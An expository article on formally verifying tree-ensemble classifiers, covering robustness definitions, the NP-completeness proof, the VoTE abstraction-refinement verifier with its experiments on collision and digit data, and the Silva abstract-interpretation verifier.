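# Abstraction-refinement verification of tree ensembles, compared with other verifiers for trees and neural networks

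## Tree ensembles, the properties to be proved, and why proof is hard

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. People use them mostly on tabular data, where each input is a row of values such as age, income and number of past loans. According to *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), practitioners still prefer them for this kind of data.

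Formal verification of a tree ensemble means proving that the trained model has some property on every input in a region, for instance that no small change to a given input alters the prediction. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking them one by one. Abstraction-refinement does this by using an abstraction, a simpler description that covers everything the model can do on a region, and possibly more. If the property holds for the abstraction, it holds for the model. If the abstraction is too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier refines it, usually by splitting the region into smaller parts, and tries again. Other verifiers pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver or search the trees' leaves directly. Researchers have built verifiers of all these kinds for neural networks too.

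### Trees, leaf boxes and ensembles

A decision tree takes an input from its root to one of its leaves. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed threshold, such as x1 ≤ 5. Inputs that satisfy the comparison go to the left child and the rest go to the right. The leaf at the end of the path holds a number, which is the tree's output. Some trees have nodes that combine several features, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note that ensembles seldom use them, partly because they take more work to build.

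Since every comparison involves a single feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf form an axis-aligned box, the leaf box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute these boxes in one pass from the root, whose box is the whole input space. If a node's box has the interval (l, r] for feature t, and the node compares feature t with the threshold η, then the left child's box has the interval (l, min{r, η}] for that feature, and the right child's box has (max{l, η}, r]. The other intervals stay the same. The leaf boxes of one tree cover the input space without overlapping, and the tree's output is constant on each of them.

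Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, write an ensemble of B trees as

f(x) = p(t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_B(x)),

where p is a post-processing function. For a random forest, p divides the sum by B. For gradient-boosted trees, p leaves the sum alone or, in classifiers with several classes, applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. With two classes, the sign of the sum usually decides the prediction. With more, each class has its own total and the largest wins.

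Each tree in a random forest learns from its own random subset of the data, while boosted trees are trained one after another, each compensating for the errors of the trees before it. After training, both kinds of ensemble are sums of trees, so a verifier can treat them alike. Some random forests take a majority vote instead of an average, but counting votes is also addition. The two kinds still differ in shape, because boosted trees are usually shallow, often 2 to 10 levels deep, and a boosted ensemble gains complexity by having more trees.

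A random forest and a boosted ensemble can take different amounts of time to verify even when they have the same number of trees and the same maximum depth. On a task of predicting vehicle collisions, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier VoTE took 286 seconds in 2019 for a random forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 10, and 69 seconds for a boosted ensemble of the same size.

### Robustness at ε

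A classifier is robust at ε around an input x if its prediction stays the same for every input x′ in which each feature differs from its value in x by at most ε. In symbols, with c(x) for the predicted class,

c(x′) = c(x) for all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

This is a yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues note that anyone who can answer it for any ε can use binary search to find r*, the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. An attack is a program that searches for altered predictions near x. If it finds one, it gives an upper bound on r*, but if it finds none, one may still exist. A verifier gives a lower bound on r*, a distance within which no change alters the prediction.

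Some authors define robustness more strictly. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) calls the property just defined "stability" and uses "robustness" only when the prediction is also correct, because a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly stable but useless. This matters when comparing percentages between papers, since the share of test inputs reported as "robust" may or may not include misclassified ones.

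Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that wherever two classes meet, a tiny change can carry nearby inputs across the boundary. Demanding robustness everywhere would make no sense, so verifiers usually check neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, typically a test set, and their guarantees cover only those neighbourhoods. Engineers may also want to prove other properties, such as that an output stays within a plausible range or that a model satisfies a rule from their own field.

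Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, did the latter for a model that predicts whether an earthquake will move the ground sideways towards a river bank or other free face. The results illustrate why testing is no substitute for proof. Kumar trained 100 boosted trees of depth 5 on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and got 82.5% accuracy on test data. One of four rules for the model was that it should not predict spreading on flat ground, more than 2.5 km from a free face, under weak shaking. Only one site in the data met those conditions, and the ground there had not spread. The verifier found an input that met them and for which the model gave a 54% probability of spreading. The model also broke the other three rules.

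A test set could hardly have exposed this, because it had almost no points in the region. Drawing more samples can still miss a violation, since one that spans a tenth of the allowed range in each of ten features fills only one ten-billionth of the region. However many tests pass, a violation could still lie between the tested points, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. Proof is possible because the ensemble's output takes only finitely many values, one for each combination of leaves that a single input can reach.

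### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement of every formal method. A verifier is complete, or exact, if it always answers yes or no correctly, given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier is sound but may answer "unknown". This usually happens because the verifier over-approximates, meaning that it analyses some behaviours that cannot occur along with all the real ones, and one of the impossible behaviours violates the property. Tools that report such cases as violations produce false alarms.

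No fully automatic verifier can be both sound and complete on every computer program. Tree ensembles are simpler because they have no loops and finitely many leaves, so such a verifier can exist for them. The obstacle is the time and memory it needs.

Urban and Miné warn that some tools are sound only for exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In a random forest, adding the outputs and then dividing by B can give a slightly different result from dividing each output first, and near the boundary between two classes this may change the prediction. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore used 32-bit numbers and the same order of operations as the library that had trained their forests. Kumar also converted all thresholds to 32-bit numbers, and ran every counterexample through the actual model.

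### An example with three trees

Take an ensemble with two features and three trees, each with a single comparison:

- Tree 1 gives 3 if x1 ≤ 5 and otherwise −1.
- Tree 2 gives −2 if x1 ≤ 5 and otherwise 2.
- Tree 3 gives 1 if x2 ≤ 5 and otherwise 0.5.

The property to prove is that the sum stays above 0 when x1 and x2 both lie in [4, 6]. If a positive sum means one class and a negative sum the other, this property is robustness at ε = 1 around the input (5, 5), where the sum is 2.

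There are eight ways to pick one leaf from each tree:

| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum | Inputs that reach these leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | x1 ≤ 5, x2 ≤ 5 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | x1 ≤ 5, x2 > 5 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | x1 > 5, x2 ≤ 5 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | x1 > 5, x2 > 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | none |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | none |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | none |

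Only the first four can occur, because the others would need x1 to be at most 5 for one tree and above 5 for another. A leaf combination is a choice of one leaf per tree such that at least one input lies in all the chosen leaves' boxes. Papers also call this an equivalence class, output configuration, valid tuple or clique. All four leaf combinations here have positive sums, so the property holds. A verifier that overlooked the conflict over x1 would have to allow for a sum of −2.5.

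Examining the trees separately does not work either. Tree 1 alone is negative when x1 exceeds 5, and Tree 2 alone is negative when x1 is 5 or less. Calzavara and colleagues give a similar case with majority voting. The first feature of their input is 11, and an attacker may shift it by 2. The three trees split on this feature at 10, 12 and 17. Lowering the value can make the first tree vote wrongly and raising it can do the same to the second, but no single value does both. The third threshold is out of reach, so at least two votes are always correct.

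### How many combinations there can be

A tree of depth d has up to 2^d leaves, so an ensemble of B such trees has up to B × 2^d leaves in total. Checking each leaf once takes little computation, but there are up to 2^(dB) ways to pick one leaf from each tree, which is too many to check individually. For the 25 trees of depth 10 in the collision task, there are up to 2^250 combinations, or about 10^75.

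Real ensembles stay below the ceiling. Some branches end early, so Kumar's 100 trees had 2,380 leaves out of a possible 3,200. More importantly, trees in the same ensemble reuse the same features, so many choices of leaves impose contradictory conditions, as half of them do in the three-tree example. The number of choices that remain possible depends on the trained model and the region, and can't be calculated from the formula.

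### The proof that the problem is NP-complete

Kantchelian and colleagues showed that any verification method that is fast on every tree ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses over true/false variables, each offering three alternatives, such as "x0 is true, or x1 is false, or x2 is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause hold. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

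The proof turns a list of m clauses into an ensemble of m trees:

1. Each logical variable becomes a feature. A value above 0.5 stands for true, any other value for false.
2. Each clause becomes one tree, with one comparison per level for each of the clause's three variables. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. For the clause above, it is the path on which x0 is false, x1 is true and x2 is false.
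3. The leaf at the end of that path holds the penalty −m. All other leaves hold 1.
4. The ensemble's output is the sum of the trees, and the question is whether any input makes it positive.

If an assignment satisfies every clause, each tree gives 1 and the sum is m. If it violates a clause, the tree for that clause gives −m and the other m − 1 trees add at most m − 1, so the sum is at most −1. So some input gives a positive sum exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied together. Building the trees takes time proportional to the length of the list of clauses. Running the model on an input is enough to check that its sum is positive, so the problem is NP-complete.

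The same construction covers robustness at ε. If every feature of the starting input is 0.5 and ε is 0.5, the allowed changes include every assignment of true and false. If the sum at the starting input is positive, the clauses are satisfiable. If it is negative, the ensemble is robust exactly when the clauses are unsatisfiable.

The proof can be adapted to work without the penalty leaf. In a random forest with majority voting, every tree has one vote, so no tree can outweigh the rest. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a version of the proof for this case. For n clauses, the forest has one tree per clause, which votes 1 if the clause holds, and n − 1 further trees that always vote 0. Class 1 wins only if all n clause trees vote for it.

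A single input is enough to demonstrate a violation, but there is generally no comparably short proof that none exists. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) therefore places the question of whether a prediction holds throughout a region in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly.

### What this means for trained models

NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every ensemble, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The problem remains NP-complete even when trees are limited to three levels, because the proof uses only trees of that depth. But the proof constructs these trees to encode a logical puzzle and doesn't train them on data. Kantchelian and colleagues noted that the ensembles produced by common training methods might be easy cases. Some restricted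 classes of ensembles have fast exact verifiers.

In their 2016 experiments, they used an integer-programming solver to find the smallest prediction-changing alterations for 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. They then trained 1,000 trees of depth 6 on the same task, adding altered images to the training data to make the model harder to fool. On that model, the solver was still running after a day. Because both the depth and the training had changed, the comparison does not show which made the problem harder.

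Recent results on larger models are similarly mixed. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied a related defect, in which the output jumps one way and then back as a single feature rises slightly. Deciding whether an ensemble has such a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per query, their tool still settled the question for every feature in 12 of 15 models. The benchmarks had up to 1,000 trees and depths of up to 8. Finding the largest glitch was harder, and the tool ran out of time on five of the 15 models.

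Kumar's solver found each of the four violations within a second, on a model with only four features. Proving a property took longer. For a retrained model, a single query over the whole ensemble took 480 seconds to prove that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. Checking the 100 trees one at a time proved this in 0.6 seconds, because a sum of functions that never decrease also never decreases. Robustness can't be proved by checking each tree separately in this way. In the three-tree example, Trees 1 and 2 both change sign within the region, but the sum of all three trees does not.

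## VoTE: bound the output, and split the inputs only where the bound is too loose

John Törnblom and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani built VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) from two techniques they had first used separately. One goes through all the leaf combinations, which gives an exact answer but often takes too long. The other computes an interval bound on the output by adding up the trees' lowest reachable leaf values and, separately, their highest. This is quick, but the interval may be too wide to settle the question. In 2019 they combined the two in an abstraction-refinement loop that splits the inputs only where the bound is inconclusive.

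### Enumerating the leaf combinations

In 2018, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, presented VoTE's forerunner, VoRF. It starts with the region of interest and a running total of zero, and then works through the trees one after another:

1. VoRF walks down the current tree. Each comparison on the way narrows the region.
2. If a comparison contradicts an earlier one, no input remains, and VoRF abandons that branch.
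3. At a leaf, it adds the leaf's value to the total and takes the narrowed region to the next tree.
4. After the last tree, it divides the total by the number of trees. A property checker, which is a separate piece of code, then tests whether this output is acceptable for the region.
5. If it is, VoRF goes back to the nearest untried branch. If not, it stops and returns the region as a counterexample.

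The final regions do not overlap, and together they cover the starting region. The output is constant on each region, so checking one value per region gives an exact answer.

In the three-tree example, VoRF finds the conflict over x1 at Tree 2, before it reaches Tree 3. In a large ensemble, a contradiction at the second tree lets VoRF skip every combination of leaves from the later trees. The benefit depends on how often the trees compare the same features.

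The 2018 experiments show the difference. In the vehicle collision task, a forest uses six numbers to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The numbers describe the distance between the vehicles, the second vehicle's speed and direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning. A simulator supplied 30,000 training samples and 3,000 test samples, and VoRF checked robustness at ε = 0.05 around each test sample. With trees of depth 10, the time rose from 1 second for 10 trees to 449 seconds for 25. With depth 20, the same increase in trees raised the time from 3 seconds to 5,499. Extra trees therefore added more time than extra depth, since 10 trees of depth 20 took far less time than 25 trees of depth 10.

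The other task was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, whose images have 784 features (28 × 28 pixels). At ε = 1, each pixel may change by one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. By the authors' count, this allows 2^784 altered versions of an image, too many for VoRF. They therefore allowed changes only inside a 5 × 5 pixel window, which they slid across the image, leaving about 2^34 versions. Verifying 25 trees of depth 20 still took almost five hours.

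They also tried to list every leaf combination over the whole input space, with trees of depth 10. On the digits, this worked for at most four trees, and they stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. The number of combinations grew exponentially on both datasets, but on the collision data each added tree multiplied it by less than the one before. They saw no such slowing on the digits, where the trees choose among 784 pixels, so they share few features and their conditions seldom contradict each other.

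### The interval bound

For a region R, let m_b(R) be the smallest value among those leaves of tree b whose boxes overlap R, and M_b(R) the largest. The interval bound is

m₁(R) + … + m_B(R) ≤ t₁(x) + … + t_B(x) ≤ M₁(R) + … + M_B(R) for every x in R.

The bound holds because any input x in R reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. That leaf's box contains x, so it overlaps R, and the leaf's value lies between m_b(R) and M_b(R). Adding these inequalities over all the trees gives the bound. For a random forest, dividing by B preserves the inequalities.

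The argument also holds for rounded computer arithmetic if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and with the same precision as the model. Rounding can make two different numbers equal, but it never reverses their order.

Computing the bound requires reading each leaf once, or at most 25,600 leaves for 25 trees of depth 10. The 2018 version used a looser bound. Its upper limit was the largest leaf value anywhere in the forest, since an average cannot exceed its largest term, and its lower limit was the smallest. If the three trees of the example formed an averaging forest, this would give a range from −2 to 3. Bounding each tree separately and averaging the results narrows the range to about −0.83 to 2.

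Even with the crude version, VoRF proved within seconds that all the digit forests output probabilities between 0 and 1. This property is easy to prove because every leaf in such a forest already holds probabilities, but proving robustness requires a tighter bound.

The bound is loose when it combines leaves that no single input can reach, such as those that give −2.5 in the example. This can happen only if trees share features. Otherwise, some input would reach any combination of reachable leaves, one from each tree, and the bound would be exact. Shared features help enumeration by ruling out combinations, but they loosen the interval bound. A method that uses both techniques can benefit whether or not trees share features.

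### Boosted classifiers and the softmax function

In a boosted classifier with several classes, the softmax function turns the total zᵢ of each class i into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_m)).

In their 2019 paper on input-output mappings, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani extended the soundness proof to any monotonic post-processing function and counted softmax as one. Their proof requires that no output falls when any input rises. Softmax does not meet this requirement, because its outputs must add up to 1. It turns the totals (0, 0) into the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and (0, 1) into about (0.27, 0.73), so the first probability falls although neither total does.

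The error probably comes from a word with two meanings. The paper relied on Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, who proved that softmax is monotone in the following sense:

(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ 0 for all z and z′.

This condition multiplies the change in each output by the change in the corresponding input and requires the products to add up to zero or more. In the example, the products are −0.23 × 0 and 0.23 × 1, so the condition holds even though one output fell.

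The gap could lead to a false proof. Suppose that in some region the total for class A lies between 1 and 3, and the total for class B lies between 0 and 2. Softmax turns the lowest totals, (1, 0), into about (0.73, 0.27). It turns the highest totals, (3, 2), into the same pair, because adding the same amount to every total doesn't change the output. Class A would seem to have a probability of about 73% throughout the region, even if some input gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 2, which makes B the winner.

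Random forests are unaffected, since they only divide by B. Boosted classifiers with two classes and a single total are also unaffected, because the sigmoid function that turns this total into a probability always increases with it. For boosted classifiers with more classes, the written proof does not establish soundness. But there is no sign that the published results were wrong. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) ran the 2019 release of VoTE alongside Silva, another verifier. Whenever both tools solved the same number of images, they found the same number to be robust.

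Comparing the raw totals fixes the robustness proof. All the probabilities have the same denominator, and the exponential function always increases, so the class with the largest total also has the largest probability. Class A is certain to win throughout a region if its lowest total is above the highest total of every other class. In the example, A's lowest total is 1 and B's highest is 2, so the comparison correctly does not prove that A wins. *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) again calls softmax monotonic, but its algorithm for several classes compares raw totals and does not depend on that claim.

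A property about the probabilities themselves, such as "class A always gets at least 60%", requires bounds on the softmax output. Since pᵢ rises with zᵢ and falls as any other total rises, its lower bound comes from the lowest zᵢ and the highest totals of all the other classes, and its upper bound comes from the reverse. For class A in the example, this gives a range from 0.27 to 0.95. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on softmax that verifiers based on convex optimisation can use.

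In a forest, each leaf usually holds one value per class, and subtracting one class's value from another's within each leaf can give a tighter bound than comparing the classes' separate ranges. For example, a tree might have two reachable leaves that give classes A, B and C the probabilities (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The range for A is 0.4 to 0.5, which overlaps the range for B, 0.3 to 0.45. But A exceeds B by 0.05 in the first leaf and 0.1 in the second, so A is always higher. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) describes how to build an ensemble of these differences for each pair of classes. If a boosted classifier has separate trees for each class, each leaf holds a value for only one class, so subtracting within leaves doesn't tighten the interval bound.

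Comparing classes in pairs is enough to prove that a prediction never changes, because the predicted class must outscore each other class on every input, but it can't establish whether an attacker can produce one particular class. Devos and colleagues give a forest that never predicts class 0, even though class 0 outscores class 1 on some inputs and class 2 on others. Classes 0, 1 and 2 score 15, 6 and 18 on one input and 16, 20 and 8 on another, so both pairwise checks for class 0 succeed.

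### The refinement loop

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced the loop in 2019. It depends on a property checker with three possible results. The checker receives a region and the bound on the model's output there, and returns

- Pass if every output within the bound satisfies the property,
- Fail if no output within the bound satisfies it,
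- Unsure otherwise.

For robustness, the result is Pass if the correct class is the only one that could win, Fail if it cannot win at all, and Unsure if it is one of several possible winners. The starting region for robustness at ε is the box of all inputs within ε of the given one. The procedure, which the authors wrote out as a recursion in 2021, is then:

1. Compute the interval bound for the region.
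2. Run the checker. If the result is Pass or Fail, return it.
3. If the result is Unsure, take a tree that has not yet served to split this region.
4. Split the region along that tree's leaf boxes, leaving out any box that does not overlap the region.
5. Apply the whole procedure to each part in turn. Stop as soon as one part fails. If all parts pass, return Pass.

A Pass is sound because the interval bound covers every output the model can produce in the region. A Fail is sound because none of the outputs in that bound is acceptable, so every input in the region is a real counterexample. Many refinement methods have to handle spurious counterexamples, which are violations that exist in the abstraction but not in the real model. The sum of −2.5 in the three-tree example is one, but VoTE does not report it because the bound also contains positive sums, which makes the result Unsure. However,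 the loop does not run the model on sample inputs from an undecided region, which might expose a violation before much splitting.

The procedure must end because it never splits the same part of the input space on the same tree twice. Splitting on a tree leaves one reachable leaf of that tree in each part, so the tree then contributes a single known value. After splits on all B trees, the lowest and highest sums are equal, so the bound is the exact output and the checker can return Pass or Fail. Törnblom and colleagues turned this argument into a formal proof that the method is sound and complete.

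The checker needs a rule for exact ties. Törnblom and colleagues define the comparison of two intervals so that it is undecided when both consist of the same single number, which means the checker could return Unsure even after the last split. XGBoost, the library that trained their models, breaks ties in favour of the class listed first, and a checker that applies the same rule always reaches a decision.

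In the worst case, the bounds are too loose to settle any region until the last tree, so the loop visits every leaf combination. It then does more work than plain enumeration because it also computes a bound at every step. The loop saves work when a bound settles a region early, because it skips all the leaf combinations inside that region.

Memory is less of a problem. The loop finishes one part of a region before it starts the next, so it stores only the current region and the larger ones that contain it. There is at most one split per tree, so the number of stored regions grows linearly with the number of trees. Each region needs two numbers per feature. For digit images and 75 trees, that is about 118,000 numbers, or less than a megabyte, even if the loop goes through billions of regions.

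Unlike the procedure above, the 2019 implementation splits on the first tree before it computes any bound. This avoids one calculation when the first bound would have been inconclusive, but causes an unnecessary split when that bound would have been enough.

Boosted classifiers with separate trees for each class need a nested loop. Törnblom and colleagues run the procedure on the trees of the predicted class. For each region this produces, they run it again on the trees of every other class and compare the totals. If the inner run ends without a decision, the outer run splits the region further.

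Because the checker is separate from the code that bounds and splits, users can verify a new property by writing a new checker. Törnblom's *VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles)* provides the source code and an interface for writing checkers in Python. Its developers have since used VoTE to check an aircraft collision-avoidance system and to find which features are enough to guarantee a prediction.

### How the order of the trees changes the work

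In the three-tree example, the property is that the sum stays above 0 when x1 and x2 lie in [4, 6]. The first interval runs from −2.5 to 6, so the result is Unsure. If the loop then splits on Tree 1, it gets one part with x1 ≤ 5 and another with x1 > 5. Trees 1 and 2 give 3 and −2 in the first part and −1 and 2 in the second, so they add up to 1 in both. Tree 3 adds between 0.5 and 1, which makes the interval for each part 1.5 to 2, and both parts pass. The proof checks three regions in total, including the original one.

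If the loop splits on Tree 3 first, it needs seven:

| Region | Lowest sum | Highest sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | −2.5 | 6 | Unsure |
| x2 ≤ 5 | −2 | 6 | Unsure |
| x2 ≤ 5, x1 ≤ 5 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| x2 ≤ 5, x1 > 5 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| x2 > 5 | −2.5 | 5.5 | Unsure |
| x2 > 5, x1 ≤ 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Pass |
| x2 > 5, x1 > 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Pass |

The bound is loose because Trees 1 and 2 conflict over x1. Splitting on Tree 3 divides the region along x2, which leaves the conflict in both halves, so the loop has to resolve it twice. It visits all four leaf combinations and also computes three inconclusive bounds.

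A poor tree order can increase the number of regions exponentially. Suppose ten small trees replace Tree 3, each comparing a different feature with 5 and giving either 0.01 or −0.01. If the loop starts with Tree 1, three regions are still enough, since the small trees can shift the sum of 1 by at most 0.1. If it starts with the ten small trees, the bounds are still inconclusive when it reaches 1,024 regions, and it must then split each of these on Tree 1, so it checks 4,095 regions in total.

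A good order therefore starts with trees whose features many other trees share, and whose leaf values differ enough to matter. VoTE takes the trees in the order they appear in the model file, so users who want another order have to rearrange the file. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani left the choice of order to future work in 2019, and in 2021 they still called for more extensive studies of it.

The order in which the loop visits the parts of a split matters less, because the loop has to check all of them anyway if the property holds. If the property fails, visiting a part that contains a counterexample early lets the loop stop sooner, and VoTE has a heuristic for choosing which part to visit first.

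### The 2019 experiments on vehicle collisions

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured the loop's effect by running VoTE with and without it on the two tasks from 2018. They trained random forests with scikit-learn and boosted ensembles with CatBoost, and ran everything on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. Enumeration had become faster since 2018, taking 1,118 seconds instead of 10,787 for a digit forest of 25 trees of depth 10, so comparing the loop with the 2018 times would overstate its benefit.

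On the collision task, at ε = 0.05, the loop took at most 5 seconds for each of the 12 models. For the largest models, with 25 trees of depth 15, it cut the time from 1,637 seconds with enumeration to 2 seconds for the forest, and from 576 seconds to 5 for the boosted ensemble. With trees of depth 5, enumeration already finished within 4 seconds, so the loop could save little time.

The more accurate models were less robust. Among forests of 25 trees, raising the depth from 5 to 15 increased accuracy from 85.7% to 92.9%, but reduced the share of test samples that were both correctly predicted and robust from 65.5% to 35.1%. The authors suspected that the deeper trees had fitted the noise-free training data too closely, and suggested adding noisy examples.

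### The 2019 experiments on digits

The digit experiments first used the same 5 × 5 windows as in 2018, with ε = 1. The times in seconds for the whole test set were:

| Depth | Trees | Forest, loop | Forest, enumeration | Boosted, loop | Boosted, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 46 | 236 | 58 | 66 |
| 5 | 50 | 91 | 21,041 | 90 | 122 |
| 5 | 75 | 137 | over 7 hours | 127 | 191 |
| 10 | 25 | 55 | 1,118 | 63 | 107 |
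| 10 | 50 | 88 | over 7 hours | 105 | 287 |
| 10 | 75 | 141 | over 7 hours | 183 | 689 |

For forests of depth 5, going from 25 to 50 trees multiplied the time for enumeration by 89 but only doubled the time for the loop. With 50 trees, the loop took 91 seconds and enumeration almost six hours.

The gains on boosted ensembles were much smaller, because enumeration was already fairly quick there. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report speed-ups of 1.4 to 4.9 times, but the times in their table give about 1.1 to 3.8. Both sets of figures show a speed-up that grows with the size of the ensemble.

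The authors then allowed every pixel of the image to change at once, which they had not attempted in 2018. They ran only the loop:

| Depth | Trees | Forest, seconds | Boosted, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 7 | 70 |
| 5 | 50 | 851 | 316 |
| 5 | 75 | unfinished | 13,239 |
| 10 | 25 | 12 | 293 |
| 10 | 50 | 7,636 | 23,292 |
| 10 | 75 | unfinished | unfinished |

The smallest forests took less time to check than they had with windows, even though far more changes were possible. A whole-image check involves one region per image, whereas the windows require hundreds. The time advantage disappeared as the number of trees grew. The check finished for a forest of 50 trees of depth 10, which can have up to 51,200 leaves, but not for one of 75 trees of depth 5, which can have at most 2,400. As in 2018, the number of trees affected the running time more than their depth did.

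The share of robust images was also much lower with whole-image changes, ranging from 8.5% to 31.4% across all the models that finished. For the forest of 50 trees of depth 10, it fell from 80.8% with windows to 31.4%.

A few images were much harder to verify than the rest. In one of the longest experiments, a single image took 34% of the time. An average over a small sample of images can therefore be badly misleading, and the paper recommends using many test samples to measure a verifier's speed.

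In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE again with a limit of 60 seconds per image, using a newer machine and forests that other researchers had trained. In 2019, VoTE had not finished with 75 trees of depth 5. It now completed the run for that size in 7,860 seconds, leaving 84 images undecided. These were fewer than 1% of the images, but at 60 seconds each they took up almost two thirds of the time.

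Since each image is a separate problem, VoTE can also check many at once. With 32 processor cores, the same run took 296 seconds, which is 26.5 times faster than with one core. Peak memory rose only from 68 to 104 MB. Eleven more images timed out, probably because the cores slowed each other down.

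## Silva: the same idea as abstract interpretation, and its measured comparison with VoTE

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents Silva, another verifier that bounds the output and splits undecided regions along the trees' leaf boxes. Its steps closely resemble VoTE's, but Ranzato and Zanella derived them from abstract interpretation, an established theory of program analysis. This let them prove under which conditions the method always gives the right answer, even for trees whose comparisons involve several features. They also reported that Silva was faster than VoTE, but VoTE's developers later ran both tools on the same models and got a different result.

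### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is a way to find out what a computation can do on a set of inputs without running it on each one. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 to analyse computer programs. The analysis replaces each number with a description, such as "between 4 and 6", and each operation on numbers with an operation on descriptions.

Such a description is called an abstract value. If a is an abstract value, γ(a) is the set of numbers or inputs that a stands for. For example, γ([4, 6]) is the set of all numbers from 4 to 6. The abstract domain is the set of all abstract values that the analysis may use. Silva uses boxes, with one interval per feature.

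An abstract operation is sound if its result covers everything the real operation could produce. For example, if x lies in [4, 6] and y in [−1, 2], then adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives [3, 8], which contains every possible value of x + y. In general, an abstract version g of an operation f is sound if

f(x) lies in γ(g(a)) for every x in γ(a).

A chain of sound operations is also sound, because each step covers everything the previous one could have produced. Checking each operation separately is therefore enough.

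A sound operation may also cover results that can't occur. For x in [4, 6], x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [−2, 2] because it treats the two terms as independent. An operation is exact if it covers only results that can occur. Ranzato and Zanella call such an operation complete, and they use the same word for a verifier that always decides correctly.

VoTE's interval bound is also an abstract operation that turns a box of inputs into a range of outputs. Ranzato and Zanella wrote that VoTE was not designed as a principled abstract interpretation and works only with boxes. The first point is mostly about how VoTE's developers had described the tool. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* (Törnblom, 2020) states that Silva and VoTE both implement abstract interpretation and differ slightly in how they search. Verifiers for neural networks also use interval bounds.

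### Silva's algorithm

Silva receives an ensemble, an input x, and an abstract value that covers all the allowed changes to x. It computes the set of labels that the ensemble gives to x, which has more than one member only if there is a tie. It then works on a partition of the region, which at first consists of a single block:

1. For each block, Silva finds the leaves that the block can reach in every tree, and adds up each class's lowest and highest scores.
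2. It rules out every class whose highest total is below the lowest total of some other class. The remaining classes include every label that the ensemble gives anywhere in the block, and possibly others.
3. If none of x's labels remain, every input in the block is a counterexample. Silva stops and returns the block.
4. If exactly x's labels remain, the block needs no more splitting.
5. Otherwise, Silva takes the next tree and splits the block along the boxes of the leaves that the block can reach.
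6. It repeats these steps with the new partition. If only x's labels remain in every block, the prediction is stable.

Suppose four classes have totals in [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The third class always scores at least 5, which rules out the second and fourth. The first and third remain, so the block needs another split unless x has both labels.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 correspond to VoTE's results Fail, Pass and Unsure. On the three-tree example, Silva does the same work as VoTE when VoTE starts with Tree 1, and settles the property after one split.

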